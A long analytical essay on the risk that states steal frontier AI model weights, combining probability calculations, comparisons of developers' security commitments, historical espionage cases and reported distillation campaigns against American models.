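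*Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a blog post on the mathematics of long-run survival, points out that cutting the hazard early helps more than making an equal cut later. If a developer faces a constant hazard of 0.2 a year, halving it immediately lowers the five-year chance of theft from 63 percent to 39 percent. Halving it after three years lowers the chance only to 55 percent. The post also distinguishes steady hazards from one-off risks, such as the risk a developer might take when moving weights to a new data center. A move with a 5 percent chance of theft reduces the chance that the weights stay safe by a twentieth, whenever it happens.

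### This model or some model

If a model is worth a top-priority operation for 18 months, the 2 percent case gives a 26 percent chance that a state steals it within that period. The 64 percent figure doesn't measure this chance because it covers five years, and most of that risk falls after the model has been replaced.

Supporters of the accumulation argument can reply that a developer that releases a better model every 18 months always has something worth stealing. Over five years, the chance that a state steals at least one of its models while that model still matters is then 64 percent, and other developers' models add to the risk. The figure for a single model is also correct, but it applies to deciding whether that model can be kept safe, while the five-year figure applies to planning for a world in which a rival state has stolen a frontier model at least once.

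An intruder who got into the network during the life of one model may still be there when the next arrives, and so have a head start. But the developer can also protect the next model better. Suppose it holds each route to 2 percent for two models in a row, guarding each for 18 months, then builds a third that can automate AI research and holds each route to 0.2 percent. A state would have a 47 percent chance of stealing at least one of the three while it matters, but a 3 percent chance of stealing the third.

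## Whether the least secure developer decides the outcome

If several developers have frontier models of about the same quality, a state that wants one can steal it from whichever developer guards its weights worst, and the others' precautions will have made no difference. The argument holds only if the developers' security also differs and the state can tell whose is weakest.

### Five developers

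Suppose five developers have models worth stealing, and a top-tier state attacks all of them. If each has a 90 percent chance of keeping its weights safe for two years, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none loses its weights is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent.

| Each developer's chance of holding out for two years | None loses its weights | At least one does |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 90% | 59% | 41% |
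| Five at 80% | 33% | 67% |
| Four at 95%, one at 50% | 41% | 59% |
| Four at 99%, one at 50% | 48% | 52% |
| Four at 95%, one at 80% | 65% | 35% |
| Five at 95% | 77% | 23% |

If four developers each have a 95 percent chance of preventing theft of their weights and a fifth has a 50 percent chance, a theft is more likely than if all five have a 90 percent chance. Raising the four strong developers to 99 percent adds only 7 points to the chance that no weights are stolen, while raising the weak one to 80 percent adds 24.

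The third premise matters only if the state can't afford to attack every developer. A top-priority operation is expensive enough that the state might choose a single target. If four developers each have a 95 percent chance of stopping the attack and a fifth has a 50 percent chance, a state that targets the fifth has a 50 percent chance of success, compared with 14 percent if it picks at random. But the state probably wouldn't have to guess which developer is weakest, because ordinary operations are cheap enough that it could send a team against each one and put its best people behind the team that gets furthest.

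The argument supports only a limited version of the default claim, that a state will get at least one near-frontier model.

### How close the developers are

The first premise looks sound for the leading developers. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, gives Anthropic's best public model 65 points on an index that combines nine tests, the highest score in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The five-point gap between first and third equals OpenAI's gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, so a state that stole Google's model instead of Anthropic's would be about one upgrade behind.

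Further down the ranking, how close a developer is to the leader depends on the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August on an older version of the index, two points behind the leader. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version, built mostly on tests with private questions or answers. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, led by a score of 58. Google came sixth with 50, so no SpaceXAI model that Artificial Analysis had tested scored above 50. The change of tests also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12.

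That open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which published the weights on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured such gaps in days, by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind the frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, put the average lag in early 2026 at four months.

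A single score can hide the differences a state would care about most. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi scored 34 percent on a test of scientific research tasks, while the leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63 percent. Yet Kimi beat every other model on one of the nine tests. Open-weight models lag by six to seven months in hacking ability, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

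### What developers promise

The evidence that security differs between developers comes mostly from companies' own documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The study was done for SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. Scores for measures to prevent model theft varied more than those for any other way of reducing risk.

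| Developer | Score for security measures | What its policy contained |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | Nearly three pages of detail, including named encryption standards |
| Microsoft | 49% | Specific measures for high-risk models |
| Anthropic | 40% | Detailed measures for its lower security standard, but only intended outcomes for ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | 40% | Detailed measures for models of "High" capability, but not for "Critical" ones |
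| Meta | 10% | Few measures, though it stated clearly how tightly to restrict access |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0% | A statement that it had "appropriate information security standards" |
| Naver | 0% | No measures |

These scores measure how much a company has committed to in writing. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not match practice and that their scoring involved judgment. A developer with excellent security might prefer not to describe it, since a description helps attackers. The *Financial Times* ratings, which assess actual security, put OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly the same level. So there is good evidence that developers' commitments differ widely, but much weaker evidence that their security does.

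None of the developers with the most capable models promises to stop a top-tier state. Anthropic excludes targeted state operations from its security standard. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 10 percent for its security targets because the company declined to define how much security would be enough. They gave Google DeepMind 75 percent for tying its targets to RAND's levels, but the highest level it recommended was about SL4, one level too low to stop such a state. xAI gave no detail. G42, an Emirati company, had the clearest target that mentioned states. It wanted theft of its most sensitive models to be "highly unlikely" even for state-sponsored groups.

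Amazon had the highest score for security measures, but on 1 December 2026 it published Ergo's weights for anyone to download.

### When a weak developer's model isn't worth stealing

The five-developer calculation treats every theft as equally useful. If the developer with only a 50 percent chance of preventing theft has a model no better than one the state can download, that developer drops out of the calculation. The chance of a useful theft from at least one of the other four is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent, down from 59 percent for all five.

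SpaceXAI, which had promised the least security of the developers, may also have had the least to lose from theft in 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, reported that on 1 September closed models held the top four places on the older index and open models the next four. On the October index, SpaceXAI's best tested model had at most 50 points and Kimi had 46. A state that stole the SpaceXAI model then would have gained at most four points over Kimi, a free download that arrived a week later.

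But a developer can return to the frontier much faster than it can improve its security. According to Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.6 gained five points over its predecessor in just over a month. Nevo's program for reaching SL5 would take two to three years. A company that neglects security while its models are ordinary may therefore lack adequate protection when it trains one that a state wants to steal.

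The leader may also have a private model much better than its public ones. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the published scores earlier with private models, and no public index can measure that gap. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, worries most about the theft of such a model. His 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, describes China stealing a model that can automate AI research just as the United States is about to use it. If only one developer has such a model, the security of the other four doesn't affect the chance that it is stolen. That chance over two years is 5 percent if the developer is one of the four more secure ones, and 50 percent if it is the weak one.

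The leading developer's security can keep a capability from a state only until a less secure developer builds an equally good model. If the least secure rival does so three months later, the leader's security has delayed the state by three months plus however long the theft takes. That delay could matter a great deal if AI systems are doing the research, because each month may then bring much more progress than it does now. The weakest-developer argument therefore gives better reason to expect that a secret won't last than that a state will have each new model at once.

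### A common minimum standard

The obvious remedy is to require every developer near the frontier to meet the same standard. Raising the weak developer's chance of preventing theft to 95 percent increases the chance that no developer loses its weights from 41 percent to 77 percent. Companies could at least improve their commitments without inventing anything new. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on each of their criteria for reducing risk would score 54 percent, compared with a median of 21 percent.

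Current rules do a poor job of enforcing a minimum. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management is still voluntary. California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it, so a company has more ways to violate a detailed policy than a vague one. The European Union's code of practice is closer to a minimum because companies that sign it must supply policies that meet set criteria, but signing is optional.

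A minimum standard also has to be high enough. If meeting it gave each of the five developers an 80 percent chance of holding out, at least one would still lose its weights in two cases out of three. SL3 for everyone would leave all five exposed to states. Somebody would also have to check compliance. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside verification of their security in 2025, and Stelling and colleagues gave each of them 25 percent for it.

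Anthropic proposes that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough. It wants countries to align their rules so that none weakens its own to gain a competitive advantage. Its July 2026 policy also suggests that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. An agreement that included a rival power's developers could therefore reduce the number of attackers as well as improve defenses, though the rival government could still use spies to steal weights while its companies followed the rules.

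### Why exposed rivals discourage investment

Without a common standard, weak security at one developer reduces the value of good security at the others. Suppose a developer raises its chance of preventing theft of its weights from 95 percent to 99. If its four rivals are all at 99, this adds almost 4 points to the chance that the country loses no frontier model. If three are at 95 and one is at 50, it adds less than 2. The improvement costs the developer the same in both cases, so protecting a national lead gives it less than half as much reason to pay for it in the second.

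A developer still has other reasons to secure its weights. A theft could destroy much of its model's commercial value, and its managers may not want their work used to build weapons, whatever happens at other companies. These reasons are strongest for a leader with much to lose and weakest for a company whose models are slightly behind, even though better security at that company would do the most to keep a near-frontier model from being stolen.

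Several developers have written this dependence on rivals into their policies. Under the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic could judge their safeguards partly against what competitors did. Anthropic might lower its own if a rival built dangerous models without equivalent protection, because its extra contribution to the risk "would be small". OpenAI promised that it would still be more protective than the rival in such a case. Google DeepMind said that whether it followed its own recommendations might depend on the rest of the field. If one developer with a 50 percent chance of avoiding theft led the other four to let their chances fall from 95 percent to 80, the chance that no weights were stolen from any of them would fall from 41 percent to 20.

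Situational Awareness calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which each company acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Aschenbrenner thinks the country would clearly gain if every developer accepted a security program that slowed it by 10 percent, because keeping a lead at 90 percent of full speed is better than letting a rival steal the whole lead.

That comparison assumes that without the program the rival gets everything at once. If theft is only likely, whether the program is worthwhile depends on the size of the lead. A 10 percent slowdown means losing 2.4 months of progress over two years. For a country 12 months ahead, this is a fifth of the lead, so the program is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing the whole lead to theft by more than 20 percentage points. For a country three months ahead, the reduction would have to be more than 80 points. Bringing the weak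 developer up to the level of the other four reduces the chance by 36 points, which is enough for the first country but not the second.

Aschenbrenner expected American developers to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, which would make the slowdown easy to justify. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi suggests a much shorter lead, at least in public models. The case for the slowdown then depends on how far ahead the unreleased models are and on harms other than a lost lead, such as someone using a stolen model to build weapons.

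## What states have stolen and what they have failed to steal

Nobody has measured how often top-tier states fail to steal what they want, so people who think weight theft is inevitable tend to argue from famous cases. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says that Iran's secret nuclear program and most US national security agencies have failed to prevent breaches. Brundage cites similar cases, even though he rejects the strong claim. The victims in these cases differed greatly in how well they had guarded what they lost.

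### The famous cases

The design of the first atomic bombs was the best-guarded secret among the usual examples. The United States developed them at Los Alamos, an isolated site in New Mexico where soldiers controlled the gates and censors read the mail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, arrived in August 1944. By June 1945 he had given a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, passed on information about the same design without knowing about Fuchs. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved it a year or two. The Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and produce the plutonium, which limited the time saved.

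The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) guarded its secrets far less carefully. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), thieves took the Social Security numbers and other details of 21.5 million people from its databases of background checks on government employees and contractors. Brundage attributes the theft to Chinese hackers. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) found that OPM's leaders had failed to act on repeated recommendations from their own inspector general. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) adds that 99 percent of users needed only a password to log in. The committee's Republicans produced these findings, and Democrats complained that the findings were incomplete, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

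The theft from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was quick. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), OPM began watching one intruder in March 2014 and expelled it on 27 May. By then, a second intruder using a contractor's stolen credentials had been inside for 20 days without OPM knowing. The second intruder took the background files in July and August, two to four months after getting in. SecurityWeek reported that the same intruder took personnel records in December and fingerprints in early 2015. OPM discovered the second intrusion in April 2015.

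A theft from Microsoft is closer to weight theft, because the thieves took a digital secret that the company needed for a service in constant use. The secret was a signing key, a number that Microsoft used to certify the digital passes, or tokens, that let people into their accounts. Anyone with a copy could forge passes. In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began using the key to read other people's email. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, reports that a separate flaw let the key open essentially any account on Microsoft's email service for organizations. The group got into the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

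Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that a key was too old. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft drew up 46 possible explanations for the theft, but nine months after discovering the intrusion it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. The theft could have happened at any time in the seven years after the key was created, and how long it took is unknown.

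Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented case involving AI. Ding was a software engineer whose job gave him access to confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train and run large models. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that he uploaded more than 500 of these files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The trade secrets in the case were designs and specifications, not model weights.

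Google's protections were much better than OPM's. It logged data transfers, checked each device, required two-factor authentication, and limited the most sensitive files to people who needed them for their work. According to prosecutors, in December 2023 it detected a new upload within six days, and Ding then signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Around 29 December, after learning that he had pitched his own company to investors in Beijing, Google found his earlier uploads, the first of which had gone unnoticed for 19 months.

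A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. But Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". He sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). MLex's *Former Google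 engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

Citing Ding as an example of state theft goes beyond what the court found. He fits RAND's description of an OC3 insider better than its description of a state operation. That isn't very reassuring, because a trained spy in the same job could probably have done better. But copying a few hundred documents can pass for ordinary work much more easily than copying a two-terabyte file.

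The sabotage of Natanz, the Iranian uranium enrichment plant, shows that a state can get into an isolated network. Brundage cites a reported cost of around a billion dollars for Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged the plant's centrifuges. That matches the budget RAND assigns to a top-priority operation. The attackers only had to get a program of about half a megabyte in, while a thief taking a two-terabyte file would have to get about four million times as much data out. One person could still carry that much out on a drive, so Natanz is more worrying for a developer that relies on an isolated network than for one that also searches everybody who leaves.

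### Why a list of thefts gives no success rate

Intelligence services don't announce their failures. A company that stops an intruder may never learn who sent them, and if it does, it may not want to reveal how it detected the intrusion. Most of the failures that become public end in court. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to get jet-engine technology from an engineer at GE Aviation. The company worked with the FBI, the engineer arranged to meet Xu in Belgium, and police arrested him there in 2018. A US judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. If the FBI had warned the engineer to stop replying instead, the public would probably never have heard about the attempt.

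A list of thefts also overrepresents organizations with poor security. Suppose states attack 100 organizations and rob the 20 with the weakest security. The list will attribute every theft to an embarrassing lapse, such as missing passwords or a forgotten key, and omit the 80 organizations that held out. The investigations of the OPM and Microsoft breaches both concluded that the victim could have prevented the loss. Investigators tend to say this with hindsight, but the Cyber Safety Review Board could point to Microsoft's competitors that already had the missing controls.

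The record also omits an unknown number of successful thefts. Microsoft learned that its key had been stolen only because the thieves used it on Microsoft's own servers, and a customer, the State Department, noticed first. The department had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The Board heard that few organizations examined those logs closely. If the group had saved the key for a war, Microsoft might still not know about the theft. The theft of weights could stay hidden more easily than the theft of a key, because the thief can run the weights on its own machines and never has to touch the developer's servers again.

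Even when the public learns of a break-in, it may not learn what the intruders took. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which Nevo attributes to a Russian espionage group, attackers installed backdoors in 18,000 organizations. They chose more than 200 for closer attention, including several US government departments, and had about 14 months of undetected access. Nevo says they copied very large amounts of information, but that outsiders don't fully know what it was because governments classify such losses and companies play them down. A 2009 campaign by Chinese hackers hit more than two dozen companies, but only Google publicly confirmed it and blamed China.

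Some thefts take decades to become public. George Koval worked at American nuclear sites during the Second World War while spying for Soviet military intelligence. The FBI investigated him in the 1950s, but most historians learned of him only in 2007, when the Russian government gave him a posthumous medal.

The success rate can't be worked out from known cases because these two kinds of case are missing.

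| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that succeed | 100 | 500 |
| Successes the public hears about | 50 (half of them) | 30 (6 percent) |
| Operations that fail | 900 | 500 |
| Failures the public hears about | 18 (2 percent) | 10 (2 percent) |
| Share of known operations that succeeded | 74% | 75% |

In both worlds, about three-quarters of the publicly known operations succeeded, but the true success rate is 10 percent in World A and 50 percent in World B. Someone relying only on newspapers and court records couldn't tell which world they lived in.

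Nevo's remark about national security agencies avoids part of this problem. He considers the agencies as a group, including those that were not breached, and says that most were. This is much better evidence than a list of famous thefts. But the remark covers minor breaches as well as serious ones, so it doesn't show how often intruders reached what the agencies guarded best.

### Four questions about secrets that lasted

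People who think weights can be protected have their own list of examples, and it is just as selective. A secret may have lasted only because nobody wanted it. A case counts as evidence about weights only if it is clear whether a capable state wanted the information, whether it tried to get it, how long it stayed secret, and whether the state could have used a copy without further help.

| Secret | Wanted? | Tried for? | How long it held | Was a copy enough? |
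|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied reading of German ciphers, kept from Germany | Yes, but Germany didn't know the secret existed | Germany checked its own ciphers; it had no agent inside | About five years, until the war ended | Yes |
| The same secret, kept from the Soviet Union | Yes | Yes | Lost during the war | Yes |
| Britain's invention of public-key cryptography | Unknown | No known attempt | A few years, until others invented it | Yes |
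| Private keys of root certificate authorities | Almost certainly | Intruders have attacked such authorities | Since the 1990s, with no well-known theft of a root key | Yes, until browsers reject the key |
| Methods for making jet-engine turbine blades | Yes | Yes | Decades | No |

Allied codebreaking seems at first to be the most impressive case of a secret that a state failed to steal. From 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many of the messages enciphered on Germany's Enigma machines. By the end of the war about 9,000 people worked there, and any of them could have ruined the operation with one sentence, since Germany would have changed its ciphers if it had known. German officers wondered several times whether the enemy was reading Enigma, but each time they attributed their losses to something else, such as spies or radar.

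The secret was thus wanted in one sense and easy to pass on, and Britain kept it for years from Germany, a major power in a war for survival. But Germany never had a good chance to steal it. It had no agent at Bletchley, and British counterintelligence controlled nearly all of its agents in Britain. The Soviet Union had recruited John Cairncross before the war, and he gave it decrypted German messages while working at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943. The precautions that kept the secret from Germany, including good secrecy among thousands of ordinary staff, did not stop a committed spy like Cairncross who was already inside.

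Public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, is a much worse example. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that it could be done, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ didn't reveal this until 1997, but American researchers published the idea in 1976 and a practical method like Cocks's in 1977. After that, GCHQ was hiding only the fact that it had got there first. No public evidence shows that a foreign service tried to steal the work, either. The case shows that an agency can keep quiet for a long time about something of little further value to its rivals, so it has almost no bearing on the security of AI weights.

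Brundage adds nuclear weapons to the list of successes. He acknowledges close calls but points out that nobody has destroyed an American city with a stolen bomb. He reasonably argues that strong security and usability can go together, since the owners of the bombs must also be able to use them at short notice. But warheads are a poor model for weights, because the owner of a stolen warhead soon notices that it is missing, whereas someone who copies weights leaves the original in place. Nuclear designs have been protected much less successfully than the weapons themselves. Besides the Soviet thefts, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's bomb program.

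### Keys, the closest precedent

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities supply this evidence, which ultimately depends on a root key that browser makers have agreed to trust. A thief with a copy of that key could impersonate almost any website. Brundage says that such keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief and that their owners routinely protect them.

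Root keys are a good comparison with weights on three of the four questions. An intelligence service that wants to read foreign traffic has an obvious use for a root key. The key is a file that works as soon as someone copies it, and browsers have relied on such keys since the 1990s. The comparison is weaker on the fourth question, whether top-tier states have tried hard to steal one. Brundage gives no record of attempts, and a state can often get the same traffic more easily, for instance by breaking into a bank or its customer's phone.

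An intruder can use a secret key without having a copy of it, as a 2011 attack on the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar shows. The intruder made DigiNotar's systems issue more than 500 false certificates. Someone then used a false certificate for Google to spy on about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. There is no public evidence that the intruder copied DigiNotar's keys. The keys stayed in their protective hardware, and the intruder got the hardware to sign whatever they wanted. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and within a month it was bankrupt.

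An intruder who uses a root key without copying it does nearly as much harm as one who steals it. The same misuse of model weights is much less harmful, because the developer can still cut off the intruder's access. Hardware that lets people use a secret but not copy it would therefore protect a model better than it protected DigiNotar.

Root keys are easier to guard than weights, however, because their owners rarely need them. An authority can keep its root key offline in a vault, take it out a few times a year in front of several witnesses, and use lesser keys for everyday work. A developer needs its weights constantly. That makes them more like the Microsoft key stolen by a state-linked group, which belonged to a system that certified logins all day. According to the Board, the same group was involved in the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA. Those keys generated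 the login codes on devices that tens of millions of people carried.

The Board also describes how other companies responded to the same attackers. During the 2009 campaign, the attackers tried to find out where Google kept the source code for account logins, which engineers worked on it, and how organizations managed their keys. Google then rebuilt much of its login system. It began recording the passes it issued so that its servers could reject any others, and it automated key replacement where it could. Amazon and Oracle designed their systems in other ways that make forgery difficult. If these defenses have worked ever since, they are the best evidence that a company can protect a valuable secret in constant use from a persistent state. But nobody outside the companies can confirm that they have, and Microsoft also seemed to have kept its key safe until June 2023.

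Even a perfect record at Google would only partly reassure a developer trying to protect weights. Of the eight technical measures the Board lists for cloud companies, only isolated storage aims mainly to stop a thief from copying a key. The others make a stolen key or pass less useful or easier to notice. For example, replacing keys frequently makes a stolen key expire soon, giving each customer a separate key limits a stolen one to that customer's accounts, and recording every genuine pass lets a server refuse forged ones.

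Most of these protections for keys have no equivalent for weights. When Microsoft invalidated its stolen key on 24 June 2023, the thieves lost their access almost at once and went back to sending phishing emails to the same victims. A developer can't invalidate a copied model, or limit the harm by splitting the model so that each stolen piece is useful against only one customer. The security of weights has to depend on preventing theft, because it lacks the means of recovery that key security relies on heavily.

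Model weights are harder to steal than keys because they are much larger. A typical root key fits in a few hundred bytes, so an intruder who reaches an unprotected copy needs only a moment to send it out. A two-terabyte model is billions of times larger. Limits on outgoing data are nearly useless for protecting a key but can delay the theft of a model by months. Judging by the record of keys, one would therefore probably overestimate how easily weights can be stolen and underestimate the consequences of a theft.

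### Why stolen plans don't make an engine

China has wanted for decades to be able to make the blades used in the hottest part of a jet engine, which work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Manufacturers grow many of these blades as single crystals, with fine channels inside for cooling air. China has owned plenty of foreign engines that its engineers could take apart, and in 2018 American prosecutors charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers with a years-long campaign to steal engine data from Western companies. Yet China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a French-American joint venture.

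The hackers may have stolen some of the documents, even though this looks like a secret that has withstood a determined state. Prosecutors alleged that they got into companies that made parts for the engines. The difficulty was in using what they took. A drawing shows the shape of a blade, but a technician needs experience to know why half of yesterday's castings cracked and how to adjust the furnace to prevent it.

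Some technology is hard to steal because it depends on what philosophers and sociologists call tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but can't fully write down. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded from published descriptions alone, and that every team that succeeded had been in contact with people from a laboratory that already had a working laser. Tacit knowledge also protects extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on computer chips. They depend on mirrors and lasers that only a few specialist firms know how to make, so a thief with complete drawings would still need years of practice.

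Training frontier models depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Experienced engineers know which problems to expect and which measurements to trust, and a weight file contains little of that knowledge. But the weights are the finished product, so a state that runs the same calculation on stolen weights gets answers of the same quality, even if it doesn't understand how the developer trained the model.

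A computer can run stolen weights, but no machine can turn a stolen file into a working aircraft engine overnight. The engine's long secrecy is therefore weak evidence about whether a state could steal weights or use them.

Fuchs's description of the atomic bomb fell somewhere between engine drawings and a key in how much else a thief needed to use it. It removed a lot of uncertainty about the design, but the Soviet Union needed four more years and an enormous industrial effort to build a bomb. Using stolen weights requires chips, and a small operation would need only a few dozen. Ding's files were more like the engine drawings. They described how to build and manage a supercomputer, and anyone who wanted to copy Google's chips would also have needed a factory able to make them.

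### How far the cases support each claim

The record supports the default claim quite well. States and state-linked groups have stolen valuable secrets from large organizations with ordinary security, and the victims were often slow to notice. The Microsoft case is especially relevant because the company is rich, has thousands of security specialists, and knew that this kind of attacker was interested in its keys, yet it still lost one. Frontier developers that say they can't yet stop such attackers are probably right.

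The cases support the strong claim less strongly, because most of the victims hadn't used the best defenses available at the time. Los Alamos is the important exception. The US government gave the bomb project very high priority, and the Soviet Union still had several sources inside it. Supporters of the strong claim can reasonably say that a government-run AI project would also contain a spy like Klaus Fuchs. Measures that work against hackers might do nothing to stop a respected scientist with legitimate access.

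The best reply is that Fuchs had to understand the bomb to help design it, and he could carry most of what mattered in his head. A modern Fuchs could probably give away a developer's research ideas in the same way. But nobody can memorize the weights, so to take them he would also have to defeat the controls on copying or recruit people who could switch them off. Los Alamos is therefore strong evidence that secret methods will leak and weaker evidence that weights will.

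Better records could settle more than this. Under the standard for the strong claim, a defense works if it stops a top-priority operation four times out of five. If its true success rate were below that, the chance of 14 independent operations all failing would be less than

0.8¹⁴ = 0.044, or about 4 percent.

An observer who knew of 14 such failures and no successes could therefore be fairly confident that the defense met the standard. But if it did, two independent operations would both succeed at most 4 percent of the time (0.2²), so two thefts in two attempts would count against the defense about as strongly as 14 failures would count in its favor.

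The public record contains nothing close to a full count of states' successful or failed thefts. Intelligence services know much more about their own failures than outsiders do, and a friendly service could share a count of them with the people who design defenses without naming the targets. But that count would cover attacks on older kinds of secrets. It could not include attacks on an SL5 site, because no developer has built one yet.

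## Whether stealing weights is a state's best route to frontier AI

A state wants weights for what the model can do, and it can get part of that capability in other ways. It can train its own model on a frontier model's outputs, steal the developer's research ideas, hire the developer's staff, download an open-weight model, or buy and smuggle chips for its own training. The motive premise requires a top-tier state to want the weights enough to give them top priority, which it may not do if another route brings most of the benefit with much less effort.

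Foreign spies are probably interested in frontier developers. According to Defense One (2026), Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, thinks China's Ministry of State Security is now "looking at frontier model companies". Lohn (2026) points out in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, that besides their weights, these companies have a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws. A spy service could therefore run a top-priority operation against a developer without trying to steal the weights.

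### Training on another model's outputs

Toner (2026) notes in written testimony to a Senate committee that major AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies got around regional bans through resellers known as "transfer stations" and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' AI development and say it makes that work much faster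 and cheaper.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. A measurement of how much the models improved would be stronger evidence. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. DeepSeek can't have used GPT-5 to train the original R1, though it could have used it for later versions.

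Anthropic gives counts for five companies in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
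| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign to collect Claude's step-by-step reasoning to train its Qwen models is the largest Anthropic has measured. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than such campaigns gathered.

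These campaigns are cheap compared with a top-priority theft. The blogger zeetwii, in *So you want to steal a model?*, priced an earlier set of 16 million exchanges at $3.2 million, assuming 8,000 tokens each. At that rate of 20 cents per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million would cost about $30 million. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the earlier set contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At the top of that range, Alibaba's exchanges would cost about $95 million. The company probably paid less, since the resellers use stolen cards and keys as well as discounted subscriptions.

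CNAS, a Washington think tank, points out that distillation also bypasses everything a developer does to protect its weights, and that it uses the American company's chips to produce the training data, which leaves the Chinese company's scarce chips free for other work. Distillation is quick as well. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

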